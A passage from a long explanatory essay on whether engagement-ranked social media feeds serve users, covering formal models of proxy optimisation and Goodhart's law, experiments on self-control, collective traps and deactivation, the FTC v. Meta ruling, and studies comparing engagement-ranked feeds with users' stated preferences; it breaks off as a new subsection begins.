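A post that appeals only to system 1 adds nothing to S, however much she laughs at it. If each of those extra posts gave her amusement worth 1, they would leave her utility unchanged at 5 in each of the first four rows of the table. Counting the amusement as zero seems fair for a quarrel she regrets, but less so for a good comedy clip. Her behaviour can't show whether the amusement should count, and whether people's reflective answers deserve priority is a separate question.

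### A user who never lapses

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show that engagement can be a poor objective even if a user always picks the option she values most. In each round of their model, the platform shows a user two items, and she chooses one of them or neither. Popular items have the same base value, V, for everyone. A niche item is worth (1 − m)/m to its fans, who are a small share m of users, and −1 to everyone else, so its average value over all users is zero. If one user in a hundred is a fan, the item is worth 99 to each fan.

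Each option's value also varies randomly from round to round. With the distribution that Besbes and colleagues use, a user shown items with base values a and b chooses one of them with probability

(eᵃ + eᵇ)/(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ).

If V is 1, a user shown two popular items picks one 84.5 per cent of the time. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, that rate falls to 75.5 per cent for an ordinary user and rises to almost 100 per cent for a fan of the niche item. The swap therefore raises a fan's engagement by at most 15.5 percentage points, while her utility per round rises from about 2 to about 99. Engagement doesn't reflect the size of this gain because a click shows only that she preferred an item to nothing, not by how much.

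Besbes and colleagues prove that, however patient a platform is, it maximises engagement by never showing niche items if fans are rare enough. The platform then never finds out who the fans are. They compare this with a policy that starts by showing everyone one item of each type. The platform keeps showing this mixture while a user's choices suggest that she is a fan, and otherwise switches to popular items. When fans are very rare, the platform switches the first time a user chooses anything other than the niche item, so the trial lasts only about 1.1 rounds on average for an ordinary user.

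The table compares the effect of this policy with that of showing only popular items, as fans become very rare. A discount factor δ closer to 1 means a more patient platform.

| δ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A forward-looking platform loses very little, because most users go through the trial only briefly, while a fan benefits in every later round.

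The average gain is about 53 per cent, but nearly everyone loses slightly and a few people gain a great deal. Those few gain so much because, in the model, fans value niche items more when there are fewer fans. If one user in a hundred were a fan and valued niche items at 5 instead of 99, the average gain would be under 2 per cent.

The conflict with engagement also depends on how rare the fans are. By the same formulas, if one user in a hundred is a fan, a platform with δ above about 0.984 would get more engagement by running the trial. A patient platform therefore has reason to look for fairly common tastes, but it would neglect the rarest ones.

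Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform knew none of these values in advance and tastes for niche items varied more smoothly. They tested a simple policy in which the platform showed each user a mixture for a fixed number of rounds, then whichever type the user had chosen more. Again, a patient platform lost little engagement, and utility rose substantially when few people liked niche items. They leave many niches to future work. A real platform has thousands, such as wood-fired pottery and competitive ploughing, and trying them all on every user would sacrifice far more engagement than one short trial.

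### Leaving things out of the objective

A user cares about several things at once, and a ranking formula may include only some of them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when a system keeps optimising such a proxy. In one example, a recommender's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

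Revenue is easy to measure, community well-being is extremely hard, and the other two fall in between. In the example, the designers included only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point and assumes that no value can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
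| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue and engagement quality start out so low that small increases in them outweigh some loss of diversity. After the midway point, the loss of diversity outweighs each further increase, but the proxy keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score. The result depends on the attributes competing for the same resources.

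A second theorem gives conditions under which the true value ends up below any given level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks these conditions miss the ordinary cases. One example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and the true value is x + y. Neither feature can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each (6) but slightly better than starting with 2 of each (4). The theorem's conditions also exclude every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm in such cases.

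Neth proposes a simpler condition. Suppose the proxy omits a feature that is now above its minimum, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Then optimising the proxy for long enough must leave us worse off than we are now. The condition is easy to accept for something like friendship, since few people would give up all contact with their friends for any amount of entertainment.

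It is less clear that a feed could push friendship that low. The potter can still phone her friend or delete the app, whereas the theorems don't include a user who can leave. They also describe where optimisation ends up, but not how long it takes. I think the main lesson for a social media platform is the direction of the effect: anything the formula omits is at risk of being reduced whenever it competes for space with something the formula rewards.

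Adding the missing attributes doesn't remove the danger if their weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that reward everything people care about but make different trade-offs. They prove that some proxy of this kind leads to each outcome in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse, including whichever of these outcomes people would like least. In the four-attribute example, a proxy that gives revenue a weight of 10 and everything else a weight of 1 ends with a true value of 12.8, lower than the 14.1 from the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not how likely a designer is to choose one.

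Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The system could hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or people could revise the proxy regularly, each time including the attributes that matter most at that point. X already changes its weights every few months, but this helps users only if the people who change them know what the feed has been neglecting. Neth objects that designers usually use proxies because they can't measure the omitted attributes.

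### Which forms of Goodhart's law these are

These failures are all examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, where taller players are better on average but the tallest is probably not the best. How much this matters depends on the errors. If a post's true worth and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, its expected worth is half its score (measuring both from their averages),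 so posts with higher scores are still better on average.

Maximising engagement is worse for users if a few posts have enormous errors, perhaps because they provoke huge reactions unrelated to their worth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme worth, the two can become negatively correlated among the top scores. Earlier formal work discussed in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also found that the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail.

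Besbes's model is closest to the regressional form of Goodhart's law, though it fits only loosely. Clicks and utility rise together for each user, but clicks reflect so little of a fan's enthusiasm that the platform doesn't show her what she would value most.

In the extremal form, optimisation creates conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The four-attribute recommender is a clear example, because its proxy and the true value rise together until the midway point and then diverge. The potter's funny glazing videos are another example, with the turning point at p = 0.5.

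The causal form arises when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In the two-systems model, both the potter's interest and the pull on system 1 lengthen her sessions. A platform that increases only the pull lengthens her sessions without giving her anything she values, just as a teacher who alters test scores doesn't improve anyone's education.

The adversarial form involves other people with their own goals, whom all three models leave out. On a real platform, the people who write the posts also respond to the ranking. Once the potter learns that replies count ten times as much as likes, she can end every video with a question just to get more replies.

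## Whether time spent shows that people benefit

In the two-systems model, a user can spend longer on an app while getting less from it. The argument that real people would close the app if they had a better use for their time can fail because of self-control problems, habit formation or collective traps. By that argument, the potter would read if an hour of reading were worth more to her than an hour of scrolling, so every hour the platform records must be worth at least as much to her as whatever she gave up for it.

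A self-control problem is a gap between what someone plans and what she does when the time comes. The potter decides at breakfast to spend twenty minutes on Instagram that evening, then spends an hour.

Habit formation means that using an app now makes a person use it more later. This isn't harmful in itself, but it magnifies lapses. Suppose she spends 30 minutes a day on the app plus half of the previous day's total. Her use settles at 60 minutes a day. If temptation adds 10 minutes a day, it settles at 80 instead, an increase of 20 minutes.

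In a collective trap, people use a product because others do, although they would rather nobody had it. Suppose buyers in the potter's town used to come to the Saturday market and now look for pots on Instagram. If every potter left the app, the buyers would return to the market and she would sell 20 pots a month. With every potter on the app, she still sells 20, but she spends her evenings filming. If she alone left, she would sell 8, so she is right to stay, and a screen-time limit would only reduce her sales.

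### Paying people to cut down

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report on their 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. An app on each participant's phone measured time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 40 per cent wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42 per cent didn't want to change it.

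To measure habit formation, the economists spent three weeks paying a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. When the payments stopped, use rose gradually, and six weeks later the group was still spending 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group. Without habit formation, people should have returned to their old level immediately.

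To measure self-control, researchers let a random group set daily time limits for each app, starting the following day. The limits were optional and unpaid, but 89 per cent set them, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, which someone who always stuck to her plans would have no reason to do.

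Allcott and colleagues fit an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems, magnified by habit, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. That is more than twice the reduction the limits produced, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. People who don't foresee their lapses may set their limits too loosely, which could explain part of the gap. Participants consistently underestimated their future use, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song conclude in *Digital Addiction* (2021) that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and inattentive to habit formation. The two-systems model therefore probably overstates users' ability to stay away from a feed that harms them.

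The effect also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were volunteers, the experiment took place during the pandemic, and the total includes ordinary web browsing. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population, and short videos have spread widely since 2020.

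Allcott and colleagues put the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 minutes of overuse a day, that is about 27 cents per excess hour. Unlike in the two-systems model, a user gets nearly as much from an excess hour as from what she would otherwise have done. A third of her use can therefore be more than she would have chosen in advance without harming her much.

Overuse costs people in the United States about $20 billion a year. Estimates of the benefit that a single platform brings its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so overuse alone would leave most of that benefit intact. But studies of this kind usually assume that other people's use doesn't affect anyone who stays off the platform, which rules out from the start the possibility that people are trapped on it because others use it.

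### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for a trap in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how much students would need if the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate in return for money. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university deactivate, including themselves.

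The answers had real stakes because the researchers said they would draw prices at random and carry out whatever a student's answers implied. The collective deactivation, however, would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at the student's university joined the study. The table shows the average value that current users placed on four weeks of the app.

| Alternative to keeping the app | TikTok | Instagram |
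|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average TikTok or Instagram user would pay to have the app removed from her campus. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for this. Among students who didn't use the apps, 83 per cent would pay to remove TikTok and 56 per cent to remove Instagram.

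The three TikTok figures let us work out the value an average user gets in each situation, if we set that value at zero when nobody on campus uses the app.

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is −$24 minus the $55 she would need to be paid to quit on her own. Whatever the others do, she is better off using TikTok. Everyone reasons the same way, so without anyone making a mistake or lacking willpower, they all end up at −$24, although they would all prefer zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

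Bursztyn and colleagues mainly attribute the trap to the fear of missing out. Among users who would rather the platform didn't exist, it was the most common reason for staying, given by 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. But the figures above suggest that there are other causes too. Other people's use costs a student who is off TikTok $79, and it costs a student who is on it $63, the difference between $39 and −$24. Fear of missing out can hardly explain the second loss, because that student already uses the app. She may dislike her friends' constant scrolling, or enjoy having something that others lack, a possibility that Bursztyn and colleagues raise.

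They also checked whether students would want to get rid of any technology. Students placed a large positive value on keeping map apps, even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them. A general dislike of technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, although map apps differ from social media in that few people resent a friend for using one.

The existence of a trap is more certain than the share of users caught in it. When the researchers asked students directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, far fewer than the 60 per cent who put a negative value on it. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57 per cent against 46. The questions differ, since the valuation concerned a month without TikTok on one campus rather than a world without it. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take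 part in the deactivation study, and college students may fear missing out more than older adults do. Some of the researchers have also founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

### Two students with the same log

Suppose two students each spend an hour a day on TikTok. The first loves the videos and doesn't care what anyone else does, so using the app is worth $55 to her and not using it is worth $0. For the second, using it is worth −$24, but being the only one without it would be worth −$79. Staying is therefore worth $55 more than leaving for both. They open the app equally often and would ask for the same payment to give it up. Only the second would pay for everyone to leave, but she has no way to express that preference on TikTok.

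Bursztyn and colleagues express the difference in symbols. Let u(1, X) be a person's utility from using the product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) her utility from not using it. She decides by comparing these two, so her behaviour can reveal at most

u(1, X) − u(0, X).

What she gains from the product's existence is

u(1, X) − u(0, 0),

which compares her life now with one in which nobody has it. The two differ whenever other people's use affects someone who stays off. No choice she makes alone can bring about the situation in which nobody has it, so no record of such choices can show how she values it. An ordinary A/B test has the same limitation, since all the other users stay on the platform.

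Self-control problems are easier to detect. A platform can record when someone sets a time limit, and the limit shows what she wanted when she wasn't tempted. But this won't identify people who don't know they have a problem.

A trap also gives companies a reason to make things worse for people who don't join. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people without an account can't see the comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. If such a change led reluctant people to join, time spent would rise, and a platform that measured its success by time spent would count the change as an improvement.

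### How people feel after six weeks away

If people benefit from the time they spend on a platform, we might expect them to feel worse without it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. Before the 2020 US election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

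People who left Facebook for six weeks felt better by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes tested (p = 0.14). For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. In smaller experiments, an earlier four-week break from Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the $2.50 payments in the digital addiction experiment raised it by the same amount, mainly because people could concentrate better.

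People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with other apps, not with time spent with friends. People also care about more than their mood. The potter, for example, might feel calmer during six weeks off Instagram but lose half her customers.

These results seem to conflict with the trap. On average, these users felt slightly better, but people who leave alone should feel worse if being the only one without TikTok is as bad as losing $79. People may overestimate how much they will miss, which Bursztyn and colleagues allow for, or the mood questions may not capture what they lose. The experiment also included only adults willing to leave for $25 a week, who may have had less to lose than most.

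Deactivation experiments also can't show what would happen if everyone left. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that they remove one person while that person's friends keep using social media, whereas critics worry about a whole generation adopting it. Most experiments have also been in the United States and Western Europe. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, plan a worldwide field experiment, following pilots with 894 people in three countries.

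### Reasons to trust what people do

About nine in ten of the students who used TikTok or Instagram wanted money to give it up alone. People whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut down went back to most of their old use, even after their habits had three weeks to weaken. If they had found life clearly better with less social media, more of them might have kept their use low. People who enjoy an hour of silly videos may also be too embarrassed to tell a researcher that it was time well spent.

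Returning to an app is weak evidence on its own that people benefit from it, because temptation or a trap would also bring them back. The amounts people would pay or accept are better evidence, but they depend on how researchers ask. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) reports that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to stop using it, and suggests that many of them may think they are wasting their time. But people often ask more to give up something they already have than they would pay to get it, so the low figure doesn't prove that the app is worthless to them.

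### Friends' posts and Reels in court

The argument about time spent had practical consequences in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, claimed that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family. The judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 after finding that TikTok and YouTube compete with it.

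Meta's data showed that Americans spent 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, viewing content from friends. Reels, short videos by strangers, had become the most-used part of both apps. The FTC argued that users kept asking in surveys for more content from friends, and that Meta could ignore them because it had no serious competition. The judge accepted that users asked for more from friends but thought "their actions tell a different story".

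The judge relied on two of Meta's experiments. In one, Facebook put 20 per cent more friends' content in some users' feeds and 20 per cent less in others. Time on Facebook barely changed in either group. In the other, Instagram gave Reels to most users but not to a control group. Those with Reels spent almost 50 per cent more time on Instagram, opened it over 10 per cent more often and were about 5 per cent less likely to stop using it. He concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

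In the first experiment, friends' posts and the posts that replaced them kept people on Facebook for about equally long, but this doesn't show that people valued them equally. A friend's news that takes twenty seconds to read could matter more to the potter than ten minutes of videos. Using time spent to measure what she wants assumes the point in dispute.

The Reels experiment is stronger evidence, because users also came back more often. In the two-systems model, content that only makes the app harder to stop using would discourage people from opening it. But habit or a trap could also bring them back. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured was larger on TikTok, which mostly shows videos by strangers, than on Instagram.

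The judge also found that people see less from their friends largely because their friends post less. On a given day, about one in twenty active Facebook users shares an original post in the feed, and people now share mostly through private messages. The 7 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how much Instagram matters to friendships. Many of the teenagers in the Pew survey who use Instagram to keep up with friends may open the app to answer a friend and then spend half an hour on Reels.

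The FTC also cited users' falling ratings of Facebook and Instagram as a sign that the apps had got worse. The judge found that these ratings mostly followed news about the company. They rose, for example, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that he would give much of his wealth to charity. That is a good reason to distrust general ratings, but a weaker reason to dismiss a specific request to see more from friends.

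On the question of competition, the judge gave most weight to an experiment by Meta's expert John List, who paid people $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Participants cut their time by about two thirds and moved much of the freed time to YouTube, TikTok and Meta's other app. Most of their hours on the app were apparently worth less than $4 more to them than what they did instead. Total time on an app can therefore be a poor guide to its value, even for someone who would hate to lose the app entirely.

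List's participants cut down individually while their friends stayed on the apps. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more when everyone was to leave TikTok than when only one user was. An experiment on individuals may therefore understate how readily a whole network would switch, which supports the judge's view that the apps compete. But companies can compete for the time of people who would rather none of their apps existed, so evidence of competition doesn't show whether users benefit.

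## How engagement-ranked feeds differ from what users ask for

Meta's users asked for more posts from friends, but the judge gave more weight to how they spent their time. Knowing how far requests and behaviour differ helps in judging whether he was right. Researchers have compared the two on Twitter and Facebook by asking people about individual posts in their feeds. They have also tested how much people like alternative feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build them.

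### Stated preferences, considered preferences and well-being

A stated preference is an answer to a particular question about particular options at a particular time, and the question can make a large difference. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users to answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no" about each tweet, and scored these answers as 1, 0 and −1. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues asked Facebook users to rate posts from 1 (could skip) to 7 (definitely wanted to see). In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia gave people ten coins to divide among eight posts, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. Only the coins make users choose between posts, because a coin given to one post can't be given to another.

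A considered preference is what a person would want if she thought carefully and knew the relevant facts. Nobody can observe it directly. Kim and colleagues treat stated preferences as a proxy for it, which is reasonable if people think before they answer. Well-being is how well someone's life is going, and it can differ from both stated and considered preferences.

Suppose a rival of the potter posts his monthly sales figures. In a survey, she says she wants more posts like that. After thinking it over, she might realise that she learns nothing from them and only ends up copying his prices. Her stated and considered preferences would then differ. A friend's post about his divorce may make her sad all evening, but she would still want to see it no matter how long she thought about it.

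### Ten tweets from each feed

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet without showing which feed it came from.

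The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Readers' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| The tweet makes me angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed contained much more anger than the chronological feed, which showed the newest tweets from accounts users followed. Users wanted the engagement-based feed's tweets barely more, and they wanted its political tweets less. If scores followed a bell curve, the rise of 0.47 standard deviations in anger would take an average score in the chronological feed from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. The rise of 0.06 in how much users wanted the tweets would take it only to the 52nd.

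Political tweets in the engagement-based feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the opposing side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). All these differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes.

Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-based feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms choose ranking formulas partly by whether users come back. Readers felt slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. A feed can apparently heighten readers' emotions in general without being much better at giving them what they ask for.

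Readers might misjudge how angry an author was, especially one they disagree with, so Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets themselves. Its answers showed a similar pattern. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and X has changed its ranking system several times since. The comparison also probably doesn't capture the full effect of ranking. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because these do well, some of that anger will be in the chronological feed too.

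### Three feeds on Bluesky

A team led by the psychologist William Brady randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans to one of three feeds it had built, for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which *Nature* published in 2026. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users who post a great deal. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), this third feed did not select for a range of political views or remove controversial content.

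Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight gives a figure of 57.3 per cent for political posts after the election. The two accounts may use different measures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

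After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. This is useful evidence because they were judging a feed they had used for weeks, whereas Milli and colleagues' participants rated tweets one at a time. But enjoyment can differ from a considered preference, since someone might enjoy a calmer feed and still think she ought to see more of a bitter election dispute.

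Surprisingly, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, even though it was designed to get reactions. Perhaps the researchers' system predicted reactions less well than the big platforms' systems do, or eight weeks was too short to show an effect. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the study engaged with the divisive posts. Small groups wrote most of the extreme content and reacted to it, and ranking systems that amplify a community's reactions can spread it to everyone else.

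For example, suppose five users in a hundred comment on every quarrel they see, and the other 95 comment on one quarrel in a hundred. Each of the hundred comments on one glazing tip in twenty. If they all see one quarrel and one tip, the quarrel gets 5 + 0.95 = 5.95 comments on average, and the tip gets 5. A system that ranks by total comments puts the quarrel first, although 95 of the hundred users are five times as likely to comment on the tip. A system that predicts each user's reactions can avoid this mistake if it has enough data about that user. For a new user, it has to rely more on what other people did.

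### What happens when toxic posts disappear

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found that people used platforms less when they saw fewer hostile posts, which we might not expect if people dislike such posts. In July 2022, they recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a random 391 of them for six weeks, without telling them.

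An algorithm scored each text by the share of people likely to find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that someone might leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, which came to 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies. The average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73 per cent.

People in this group spent 9 per cent less time on Facebook and 7 per cent less on YouTube than they otherwise would have. Their time on Twitter didn't change significantly. They opened fewer comment sections on Facebook and Twitter, and spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of what they wrote also fell, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts.

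Overall engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations, and the drop was significant only at the 10 per cent level under a more conservative statistical method. The result for Facebook was more robust. Still, a platform that tested this change by measuring time spent would probably reject it.

A simple revealed-preference argument would imply that hiding toxic posts made these users worse off. In a final survey, the researchers found no significant effect on well-being or on how much people would pay, or want to be paid, to keep the extension. But only about half the participants answered, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

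Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 4,120 American adults, to measure both curiosity and dislike. Participants practised transcribing posts, then named the lowest payment they would accept for transcribing a hundred more. The lowest bidder would get the job and be paid the second-lowest bid, so participants did best by bidding truthfully. If a participant would do the work for $12 but asked for $15, she could lose the job to someone who asked for $13, and miss a payment she would have accepted. If she asked for $10, she could have to do the work for $11, less than her minimum.

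One of the practice posts appeared in either a toxic or a milder version. For example, some people read a sentence expressing hatred of Black people, while others read the same sentence about Mondays. People who saw the hateful version were 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so took time and earned them nothing. They also asked for 62 cents more to transcribe further posts (p = 0.038), on top of an average of about $13. So the toxic version seems to have drawn people in while making the work less pleasant.

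The experiments are good evidence that some toxic content raises engagement, but only suggestive evidence that people would rather not have seen it. The difference in price was not significant among people who had passed every comprehension check, nor when the researchers left out their pilot study. Swearing made no difference to the price, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining than the polite version. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned, but their May 2026 revision of the abstract does not include this statement.

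Hostile or poor material does well partly because of ranking systems, but people's own reactions can also favour worse sources before any algorithm learns from them. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, studied over 10 million posts with links to news on seven platforms. Links to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7 per cent more likes and shares than links to the highest-quality sites posted by the same user. The pattern also appeared on Mastodon, which doesn't rank posts by engagement.

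Kalra (2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, in which some users got posts in random order instead of a personalised ranking. These users saw 27 per cent less toxic content, but they used the app 35 per cent less and shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts. Some of the demand for toxic posts evidently came from the users themselves. The large fall in use also suggests that personalised ranking gives people much that they want, along with things they don't.

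### Quick reactions and slower choices

Agan and colleagues tested one explanation for the gap between what people say and what they do. Prejudices and other biases influence people more when they decide quickly. An algorithm trained on quick decisions should learn these biases, even from users who would reject them on reflection.

In their model, a user clicks on a post that is worth u to her with probability

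1/(1 + e^(−u(1 − bg))),

where g is 1 if the author belongs to a different social group and 0 if he belongs to hers. The bias, b, is larger when she decides quickly. Suppose two posts are each worth 1 to her. She clicks on the one from her own group 73 per cent of the time. She clicks on the other 71 per cent of the time if she decides slowly (b = 0.1) and 62 per cent if she decides quickly (b = 0.5).

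Ranking can turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in position. If the system sorts posts by these probabilities, it places every post from her own group above posts of equal worth from the other group, whether the gap in click probability is eleven percentage points or two. The formula makes sense only for posts she values, because if u is negative, the same bias makes her more likely to click on the other group's posts.

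To test the idea, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from strangers' recommendations. The researchers randomly attached names that suggested each recommender's race and gender. People who had plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone of their own group, while people rushed by a fast-moving countdown clock were 3.1 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher on average, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

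A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. Neither the rushed nor the unhurried participants significantly favoured their in-group, and the estimated bias was slightly smaller for the rushed participants. Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices showed more bias than the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms can reveal biases too faint to detect in people's choices. But it is hard to see why the algorithm trained on rushed choices would be more biased if the choices themselves were not.

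The researchers then studied Facebook itself. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated the posts from people that appeared among the first 60 in their News Feed. Facebook ranked posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by people of other races. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places.

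People You May Know, which suggests new friends, showed no detectable gap in either country. Users say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, which fits the theory. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and users rated suggested friends on how familiar they were, not on how much they wanted to add them.

For 104 of the American users, they compared wishes, feed and behaviour directly:

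| Set of posts | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| The ten posts the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten posts in the feed | 50.5% |
| The last ten posts the user had reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

The feed favoured users' own race more than they said they wanted, but less than their reactions did. Those reactions partly reflect the feed, since people can react only to posts they have seen. Even so, a system that treated reactions as a full account of what users want would favour their own race more than they asked it to.

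### What a feed based on users' answers would contain

Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking by stated preference makes people's feeds less hostile and more open to others when it comes to politics. For each user, they made a third feed of the ten tweets the user had rated highest out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random.

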